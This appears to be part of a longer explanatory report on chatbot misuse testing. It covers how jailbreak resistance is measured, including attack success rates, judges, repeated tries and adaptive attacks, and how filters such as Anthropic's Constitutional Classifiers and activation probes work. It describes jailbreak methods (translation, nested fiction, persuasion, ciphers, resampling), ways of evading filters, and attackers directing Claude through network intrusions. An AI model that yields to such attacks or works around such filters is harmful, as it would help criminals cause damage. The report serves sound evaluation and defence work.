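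Google also said that the agency had tested earlier models. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that ChatGPT had become considerably safer since then, including with the GPT-6 models. To support this, OpenAI reran the requests behind the 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra. It generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, and it refused the prompts that had led to the three unacceptable responses.

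The replay is encouraging, but nobody outside OpenAI has verified it, and it was a static test. The investigators had written those requests for an older model, changing their approach whenever it refused. Astra would have refused at different points, and they would have tried something else. A fair comparison would require a new team to spend another 12 hours attacking Astra, with the same freedom to adapt.

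SpaceXAI said that it moderates some accounts more strictly than others, and that paid accounts in the United States, like those the investigators used, pose less risk than free or foreign ones. This may be a sensible way to allocate limited attention, since paying customers are easier to trace. But it also means that anyone in the country with a subscription could use Grok with weaker protections. The company told GAO that it had since improved every layer of its system, including its training of the model to refuse requests with hidden criminal intent.

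Outsiders have trouble judging any of these replies because the prompts are secret. According to Scripps News, Anthropic said it could not verify the findings and asked the agency for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. There is a good case for keeping the prompts from the public, but giving each company the prompts used on its own product would carry much less risk than publishing them and would let the company test its repairs.

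### Would a search engine have done as well?

Anthropic's main objection was that GAO could not measure "uplift", the amount a user gains from a chatbot, because it had no baseline for what the investigators could have done without one. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, International Business Times UK reports.

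GAO claims in its summary that the chatbots produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The figure of hours comes from its tests, but the tests did not measure how long the same planning takes without a chatbot. The claim is plausible, but without that comparison, how much time the chatbots saved is a guess.

If the chatbots did save that much time, it would matter even though the information was already public. A person who has to spend weeks on research may lose interest, make a mistake that draws attention or mention the plan to someone who reports it. By shortening the research, a chatbot could leave less time for these things to stop an attack. It could also help people who would never have managed the research. Checking only whether the information exists elsewhere does not measure either effect.

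The added risk can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

added risk = P(usable plan with chatbot and search engine) − P(usable plan with search engine only)

To estimate the added risk from a chatbot, researchers would recruit people with similar knowledge and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups would get the same task, time limit and ordinary internet access, but only one would also get the chatbot. If 30% of the internet-only group and 45% of the chatbot group produced a usable plan, the added risk would be 15 percentage points. A trial would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, so four tests are far too few.

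The two groups could also differ in speed, so the researchers should record how long each person takes. They would also have to choose participants carefully, because beginners might gain a great deal from a chatbot and still fail, while experts might succeed with or without one. A trial with only beginners or only experts could miss a real effect on the other kind of participant.

Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The bomb squad commander who confirmed the chatbots' design could not make this comparison, because the investigators had not prepared a rival plan using a search engine. Blind grading also guards against bias, since chatbots write fluently and confidently, and a grader who knows that one wrote a plan may be too impressed by it or too suspicious of it.

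In early 2024, OpenAI ran a trial to test whether GPT-4 helped people answer questions about creating a biological threat. Half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students. Some could use only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to what current models add.

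Even a good trial would answer only part of the question. Its participants would be volunteers who know that nobody will come to harm, and they would stop at a written plan, whereas a real attacker has to obtain materials, avoid the police and carry out the plan. Researchers would also have to decide whether the control group may read the AI-generated answers that many search engines now put above their links. Either choice is reasonable, but the results will differ, because a trial that allows these answers measures what a chatbot adds to a world that already has generative AI, while one that excludes them measures what the technology as a whole has added.

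### Evidence from real crimes

Actual use in crime would be the most direct evidence that chatbots help criminals. There are some cases, but not all of them show that a chatbot made a difference. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, expanded an investigation of OpenAI after a deadly shooting at Florida State University, according to an article posted by the House Homeland Security Committee. The suspected gunman allegedly discussed plans for a campus attack with ChatGPT beforehand.

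If the allegation is true, it shows that a person planning violence turned to a chatbot. To establish that the chatbot added risk, investigators would need to find something in the conversation that he did not already know, could not easily have looked up, and later used. They might equally find that he got nothing of value or that the model refused. They might also find a missed chance to alert the police, which would be a failure of monitoring even if the answers were harmless.

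The evidence is stronger for cybercrime. In a letter published by Senator Hassan's office, she and Senator Joni Ernst cite intrusions carried out with Claude, several of them successful. In one case, the attackers got Claude to explore a victim's internal network by itself and pick out valuable systems such as databases. Claude did part of the work, so there is little doubt that the criminals used it for the crime itself.

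In the bombing and grid tests, the chatbots gave information and a person would have had to do the rest, so a search engine is the natural control. But a search engine can't break into a network, so the better comparison for an AI agent, meaning a model that can use software and take actions without a person directing each step, is with the hacking tools and skilled people that criminals already had. Walsh made a similar distinction to Cybernews, saying that a chatbot can plan a holiday but an agent could one day book it, and that in cybersecurity agents are already "doing the thing".

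## How is resistance to jailbreaks measured?

An attack success rate depends on the researchers' choice of harmful requests, the attacks they use, the number of tries each attack gets, and the human or automated judge that decides which answers count as harmful. Changing any of these can move the rate by tens of percentage points, even if the chat model stays the same.

The usual calculation counts requests, not answers. The researchers collect one or more answers to each request, and the attack succeeds on that request if the judge marks at least one answer as harmful:

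attack success rate = requests with at least one harmful answer ÷ all requests

Suppose a model answers each of 50 requests 100 times, and 25 of the requests get one harmful answer each. The attack success rate is 50% if it counts requests that got at least one harmful answer, but only 25 of the 5,000 answers (0.5%) were harmful. The first figure matters to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, while the second is the chance that a single try works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that it is often unclear how studies calculated their rates.

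### Choosing the requests

Many studies use AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 with their automated attack. A language model wrote the requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model with a weakness on that one subject is penalized 24 times. Other collections contain questions that nobody could answer, such as one that asks whether the user's symptoms mean cancer but lists no symptoms. Some requests aren't clearly forbidden. One asks about edible marijuana, which is legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered it.

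Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in a large comparison of jailbreaks that used 160 requests. Models answered 31% to 52% of these without any jailbreak, partly because many were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Jailbreaks reportedly worked especially well on political requests, a category OpenAI's policy prohibited, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten political requests clearly broke the policy.

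Researchers published three benchmarks in 2024 to make such tests more uniform. HarmBench provides a common set of requests and a trained classifier to judge the answers. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, so it can also catch models that refuse too much. StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories that the major providers all prohibit. Each request is specific enough to grade, and a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This makes the answers safe to publish, but it also means StrongREJECT can't test whether a model would reveal dangerous knowledge that is hard to find.

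### Choosing the judge

The simplest judge is keyword matching, which looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a successful jailbreak. But an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless, because the model may misunderstand the question, ramble, or agree to help and then give no information. An earlier study reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full answers, they found that most were empty or incoherent, and that the one about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

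StrongREJECT therefore has a language model grade each answer for its usefulness to the attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates how specific and how convincing the answer is on five-point scales, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal and a completely vacuous answer both score 0.

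To check this judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models. They compared these ratings with the scores from several automated judges:

| Judge | Average error (scale of 0 to 1) | Agreement with people on ranking jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
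| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT grader | +0.01 | 0.85 |

A positive error means that the judge overstated the success of the attacks. In the last column, 1 means that the judge ranked the attacks in the same order as people did, and −1 means that it ranked them in the reverse order. Keyword matching did worse than a random ordering on average, because the attacks it ranked highest tended to be the ones people found least useful. Souly and colleagues had an interest in their own judge doing well, but the HarmBench classifier, which other researchers built, did almost as well.

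The choice of judge still matters two years later. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid near-duplicates. They judged the answers by keyword matching, with a trained classifier, and with a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. These are average success rates across the three models for four of the attacks and for the plain requests:

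| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Automated rewriting | 88% | 15% | 23% |
| Nested fiction | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| None | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Translation scored highest of the eight attacks with the first two judges and lowest with the third. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 answers that one of the models, Vicuna, gave to the translated requests, and in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English. The judges differ in more than their strictness, though, because the classifier was the strictest judge for nested fiction. Without answers that people have labelled independently, the study can't establish how often each judge was wrong.

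A judge's mistakes can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues express this as a formula, here in simplified notation:

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to half of the requests. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%, its measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so its overall accuracy does not reveal this difference in error. Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, is a real example. It had a distinctive way of answering safely, which two judges often mistook for compliance.

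Wrong flags matter most when the true failure rate is low. If a model fails on 1% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of those failures but also wrongly flags 3% of the other responses, the measured failure rate is almost 4%, and most of that comes from wrong flags. Many recent models have single-message failure rates in this range, so small differences between them mean little unless someone has checked the judge on each model.

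### Does a jailbreak make the answer worse?

Some jailbreaks lower the quality of the answer even when the model is willing to help. A model that has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate role has more chances to make mistakes. Souly and colleagues tested this by putting jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions that GPT-4o had no reason to refuse. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers. But a few jailbreaks, including some based on persuasion, still got useful answers to harmful requests.

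Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the "jailbreak tax" in 2025 and found that it ranged from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the attack. They tested Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the loss appears to be much smaller on stronger models. In the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless science questions, mostly in biology, and measured the drop in accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, set to think as long as it could before answering, lost 7.7%.

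The extra thinking may explain part of that gap, but the loss also tended to shrink from weaker to stronger models even without extra thinking. A better model gives the attacker a better answer once its refusal fails. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku could not. GPT-4 had the same advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo in Wei and colleagues' tests.

The jailbreaks reduced performance more on harder tasks. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance on an agentic task by 40% on average. The main tests were multiple choice, which is easier than writing out a correct procedure, so they may understate the loss for an attacker who needs detailed instructions.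 Zhu and colleagues also assume that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less accurate when they argue that it is safe. The attack they consider the strongest against Anthropic's filters reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. Anthropic had little commercial reason to exaggerate how useful its models remain after a jailbreak, which makes the finding more credible.

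### Counting the tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An attacker who makes 300 attempts therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from failure. Suppose that 300 independent tries all fail. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p for which that would happen only 5% of the time:

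(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a tester makes 300 jailbreak attempts and all of them fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing a success. But the rate could still be just under 1%, in which case an attacker making another 300 attempts would probably succeed at least once. In general, n failures in a row give an upper bound of about 3/n, so a tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 0.01%.

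Real tries are not independent, mainly because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each try, an attacker who tries each one 300 times will get answers to about 95% of them. If one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is also 1%, but the attacker will still have answers to only 1% of the requests after 300 tries at each. Most real cases fall in between. In Larsen's repeated tests, for example, the verdict changed for only a minority of prompts.

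Tries are also not independent. A person who reads a refusal can write a better prompt next time, so 300 failures by a script are weak evidence of what a thoughtful attacker would achieve with a few more tries. Repeating the same prompt at a low temperature may produce nearly the same answer each time, so 300 tries may provide little more information than one. The vendor may also notice the attempts and close the account, preventing later tries.

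Comparisons between attacks are misleading when one gets more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues that reported an 89% success rate for a new method and 31% for GCG, an established one. The new method took the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got a single answer at the end of a long automated search. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The new method may still be better, but the two percentages don't establish that it is.

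Repeating a harmful request unchanged can work nearly as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. In the comparison with 160 requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks, given about 50 tries per request, succeeded on 88% of them against a small Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature and got harmful answers to 83%. They used a slightly different judge, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%. Raising the temperature helps because it gives many requests that almost never worked a small chance of working on each try, even though the average chance may hardly change.

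Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. Their Llama 2 model gave no harmful answers when they sent 50 plain requests once each. When they sent each request 100 times, the StrongREJECT-style judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. One of the researchers checked informally and put the figure at about 42%. Keyword matching gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent answers as harmful. More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers to the same request.

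The number of tries allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues first tested attacks on Vicuna, automated rewriting had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for nested fiction. They then allowed each method at most five answers per request, which gave nested fiction more answers than before and rewriting fewer. Nested fiction's success rate rose to 66%, and rewriting's fell to 16%. They had also cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. They recommend reporting success rates at several limits on the number of tries, and giving unmodified requests as many tries as the attack gets.

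### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Static tests use a fixed set of attacks. They are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them exactly, which makes them useful for checking whether a new model has become worse. But developers can train a model against the attacks in the test. In 2024, Souly and colleagues found that two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, and suggested that developers may have trained the newer models against this type of attack.

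Researchers in image recognition learned about this problem a decade earlier. They had found that small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, could make a program mislabel it, and they called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Many defences followed, and their inventors often reported that the known attacks no longer worked. Other researchers then broke the defences with adaptive attacks, which are modified to suit a particular defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences this way, although the inventors had tried to test them against such attacks. Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and persistence, and people may not try hard enough to break something they have built.

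Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works, because a secret design may leak or be worked out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that research on chat models has neglected this lesson. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

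This is strong evidence that a good result on a static test is a poor guide to resistance against a determined attacker. It is weaker evidence about how much the defences would slow an ordinary criminal, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that adds several days of work may still deter some people.

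Chat models are also harder to test than image-recognition models in one respect. Algorithms that need fairly little compute find adversarial examples for image recognition better than people can, but Nasr and colleagues note that expert humans still regularly succeed against chat models where automated attacks fail. A convincing test therefore needs skilled people, who cost more than a script and whose results are harder to reproduce.

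Evaluators have begun to measure effort as well as success rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, this once took minutes and now takes longer, although the institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Measuring time also avoids a weakness of success rates, which all approach 100% when the attacker has enough time.

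Testers can also make up for having less time than a real attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving the red team, the people who attack a system to test it, full knowledge of the defences or a version with looser safeguards. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the defences, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

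### What an evaluation should disclose

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) proposes that developers start by stating what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are defending against and what they assume about those attackers. Developers should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and explain why all this is enough. The evidence can include static tests, automated attacks and red-teaming, and outsiders should either collect some of it or review what the developer has collected. The institute also recommends sharing the final justification with outside reviewers and sees value in publishing a redacted version. The guidance is voluntary, and each developer states its own requirements, so two companies can follow it and set very different standards.

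To help readers judge a result, the evaluator should disclose what access the attackers had, including whether they could inspect the weights and whether they knew how the defence worked. The evaluator should also say whether the filters were running. Cisco's tests, for instance, ran without filters, so they measure something different from tests of a consumer app.

Effort covers the number of people, their skill, the hours they spent, and the computing power and any other models they used. The budget is the most the rules allowed, such as a maximum number of tries per request. The stopping rule determines when an attack ends. If a team stops at its first success, the time it took is a direct measure of effort. If it gives up after 20 hours, we know only that it needed more than 20 hours. A report that "no jailbreak was found" may mean only that the team ran out of money.

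Nguyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose how they define success, what score an answer must reach, which version of the judge model they used and how they chose which answers to grade. Evaluators should also compare the judge's verdicts with independent human labels across several attacks, languages and styles of answer. Where possible, the judge should be a different model from the one that guided the attack. Otherwise the attack may become tuned to that judge, and the success rate will include answers that no one else would consider harmful.

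The evaluator should also report how often the defence blocks harmless requests (its false positive rate), which is separate from the judge's mistakes. Without this rate, nobody can tell whether a new version has become better at recognising harmful requests or only stricter. Some of the harmless test requests should cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, because a chemistry filter that allows every question about cooking may still block ordinary chemistry homework.

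*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could combine such evidence into an argument about risk. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the number of successes against the time spent. The developer adjusts these curves for safeguards tested separately, such as account bans, and extends them into a smooth trend. A curve is more informative than a single percentage because it shows what an attacker gains from another hour or week. But the trend is least reliable for the most determined attackers, who spend more time than the red team did. Progress may also come in jumps. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak after weeks of failure can use it on most of the remaining requests that afternoon, and anyone they share it with can skip the weeks of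 work.

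## How do external filters work, and what do they cost?

### From word lists to language models

The simplest external filter is a list of forbidden words. It takes almost no computing power, and anyone can see why it blocked a message. But it only matches words, so it blocks a novelist who mentions a bomb and misses a harmful request that misspells a forbidden word. In 1996 AOL's obscenity filter kept residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, from opening accounts because the town's name contains a swear word. Matching against a list still works well for content that circulates in nearly the same form, such as known images of child abuse.

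A small trained classifier can take some context into account. People label thousands of messages as acceptable or unacceptable, and training adjusts a small language model until it predicts those labels well. The classifier scores each new message for categories such as hate or self-harm, and the vendor blocks messages that score above a chosen threshold. Websites used similar tools to moderate comments before chat models became popular.

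Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, argued that these tools were a poor fit for chatbots because they did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a chatbot answers, did not let customers change the policy they enforced, and used small models that understood less than large ones. The researchers, who worked at Meta, used a language model as the judge instead. Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and their answers, and the researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on three quarters of them.

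For each check, Llama Guard receives a policy in ordinary language, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names any category the text violates. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an acceptable question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot gives an unacceptable answer, suggesting that the user steal one from a zoo. Because the policy is part of the input, a company can edit it without retraining the filter. The company can also choose how strict the filter is, because the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" works as a score.

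Chatbots normally display an answer as they write it, so a company whose filter judges only finished answers must either make users wait or risk showing them harmful text before the check is complete. A streaming filter avoids the wait by scoring the answer after every token and stopping it when the score gets too high. But it has to judge incomplete text, and it can't take back what the user has already read.

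Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, estimated how often harmful information gets out before a streaming filter stops an answer. They took about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut each flagged answer at the point where the output filter would have stopped it. A language model classified 117 of the shortened answers, or about 1.2% of the original 10,000, as containing harmful information. In an earlier test, a programming error in the software around the filter also let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

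### What each filter can see

An input filter checks the request before the model answers, so blocking a request also saves the compute needed to answer it. The filter can catch openly harmful requests and attempts to agree on a code with the model. But because it runs before there is an answer to check, it can miss harmless-looking requests that lead to harmful answers.

An output filter checks the model's response before it reaches the user. It doesn't need to detect the jailbreak, because instructions for making a weapon look much the same whether the model gave them in a role-play or in reply to a poem. It can fail when the user has got the model to disguise the answer, since the disguised text may look harmless to a filter that doesn't also check the request.

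A filter that checks the whole exchange can compare the answer with the request, so it can catch an answer that is harmful only in light of the question, or a request whose purpose becomes clear only once the model starts to answer. It is generally more expensive to run, because a capable model has to process both sides of the conversation. It does not cover the user's other conversations, which account monitoring has to handle.

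### How Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented of the stronger filters. The January 2025 version consists of two language models, one to check inputs and one to check outputs. They are named after their "constitution", a set of written rules for what to block and allow.

The published example covers chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled list, and with evading the controls on buying them. The list of allowed subjects is much longer and includes medicines, cooking, batteries and school laboratory work. Adding training examples based on the allowed list improved the classifiers' performance against jailbreaks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry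 can be stricter about the rest without blocking too many innocent questions.

Anthropic then turns the rules into training examples. A version of Claude without safety training writes both harmful and harmless requests that fall under each rule, then answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. This way, Anthropic doesn't need to collect real requests for help with chemical weapons, which are presumably rare. If the rules change, it can generate a new set of examples.

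Anthropic then makes altered copies of the examples, a step known as augmentation. A model translates them, paraphrases them and wraps them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once, while keeping the same label. This is meant to counter the mismatched generalisation that weakens safety training. In the experiments, the filters generally improved when the researchers used more kinds of alteration, more training data or a larger classifier. The researchers also added ordinary harmless text from contractors to reduce false positives.

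The input classifier learns differently from the output classifier. It receives the conversation within a written description of its task and predicts whether the next words should label the conversation harmful. It also learns to block any attempt to teach the model a code, whatever the message says, because the output classifier might not be able to decode the answer.

The output classifier has an extra component that produces a score after each token. The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. A single high score is enough to end the answer, so the number that matters is the highest so far:

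estimated risk after token t = highest score from token 1 to token t

Training on this maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token in each answer affects the classifier. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with every token's score and shifted gradually to the maximum over the first three quarters of training.

The classifiers worked best when the researchers built them from a model that had only been pre-trained. A safety-trained model may apply what it has already learned about harm instead of the rules it is given, for example by treating every discussion of explosives as forbidden when the rules are about chemical weapons. The trained classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, also filtered better than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it was given only instructions and up to 32 examples.

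The last step is to choose the blocking threshold, the score above which a filter acts. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives. The filters could add no more than half a percentage point to the refusal rate on long conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The limits were looser for single messages and for a set of questions that only sound dangerous. The researchers then chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within these limits. With these settings, the guarded model blocked 95% of the attacks in a static test, compared with 14% without the filters.

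### What the first version cost

An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for practical use. The version with the longer list of allowed subjects and the recalibrated thresholds raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Most of the added cost came from checking prompts. In the sample used for the estimate, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. The input classifier therefore processed roughly 97% of the text, and it was the same size as the output classifier. The 23.7% figure is an estimate based on Anthropic's list prices and would be different for a service with short questions and long answers.

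The false positives were also concentrated among users with advanced chemistry questions. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set written by specialists. On 1,000 chemistry questions from real users, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the filters blocked another 3.4%. A research chemist might run into the filters every day, while someone using Claude to plan holidays would hardly notice them. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones were too weak at chemistry to distinguish advanced work from dangerous work.

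### How the second version became cheaper

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began with a weakness in the first design. The input and output filters worked separately, so an attacker could spread the harmful content over a request and an answer that each looked innocent. The researchers replaced the two filters with one that reads the whole exchange while the model is answering. This cut the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses by more than half, but cost 50% more than the old pair. They then made it cheaper in two further steps:

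| System | Cost relative to first design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and filter together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first saving came from a cascade, in which a small filter reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small filter can afford many false alarms, because a flag leads only to a second check. In this system, the small filter cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If running the large filter on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

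1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The rest of the reduction in compute came from newer models and better engineering. The small first filter now used about 77% of the cascade's compute, so any further large reduction had to come from that filter.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small filter with a probe. The chat model has to compute activations anyway to write its answer, and the probe reuses them. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

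probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. According to the paper, such a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

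Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. If two answers share the same opening and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, although nothing in it is dangerous. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the tokens where the probe most strongly predicted harm. This weighting gives the harmless opening little influence on training but still penalises confident false alarms heavily. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

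On a static set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as the large filter. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason not to let it block anything alone. The two made different mistakes more often than a pair of ordinary filters did, so combining them worked better than using either one. In the final system, the probe watches every exchange. When its score is high enough, the large filter reads the exchange too, and the decision depends on a weighted average:

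final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also claims that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. The experiments with fixed attacks don't test that claim, because none of them were designed to fool a probe.

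Anthropic tested the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it would have blocked 0.05%. The company describes this as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% came from a small sample a year earlier, and the first design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their own comparison. Against that figure, the drop is about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it. The reduction in computation is much more impressive than the reduction in refusals.

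OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks only at the topic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier determines whether a conversation is about biology, and a second check that uses more compute follows only if it is. A small model can recognise a topic more easily than an attack. The disadvantage is that harmless biology conversations, such as students' homework questions, also go to the second stage.

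Only a company that can read a model's activations can use a probe. A business that builds on someone else's API can add a text filter but not a probe. A probe also has to be trained for a particular model, because activations have different meanings in different models.

### Why most alarms are false

A filter can be right about almost every conversation and still be wrong about almost everyone it blocks. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. Then

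true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

share of alarms that are right = 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 in every 100 alarms are false because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Better detection would barely help, since only 1% of alarms would be correct even if the filter caught all 100 harmful conversations. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise the share of correct alarms to almost 9%.

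A second filter can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it checks the 10,095 flagged conversations, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the others. About 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 47% of the alarms are correct. The second filter can be large and slow because it processes only about one conversation in a thousand. But the system now misses 10 harmful conversations instead of 5.

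This result depends on the two filters making different mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a harmless question about pesticides, for example. If the second filter cleared only 80% of the false alarms, leaving 2,000, only 4% of the remaining alarms would be correct. It therefore matters that Anthropic's probe and text filter tend to give different results.

A second stage also lets a vendor make the first stage very sensitive, so that the system catches more harmful conversations. Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the complete system refused 0.05%. On 10 million conversations, that would be 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. If 95 of those refusals were correct, as in the example, they would be about 2% of the total. The true number of harmful conversations is unknown, but it would have to be far higher than 100 for most refusals to be correct.

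A company's response to an alarm should depend on these numbers. Blocking one answer or sending the request to another model inconveniences an innocent user only slightly. Closing the account after a single alarm would punish about 50 innocent people for every guilty one in this example. Repeated alarms are better evidence, although a chemist doing legitimate work might set off the filter several times in a week.

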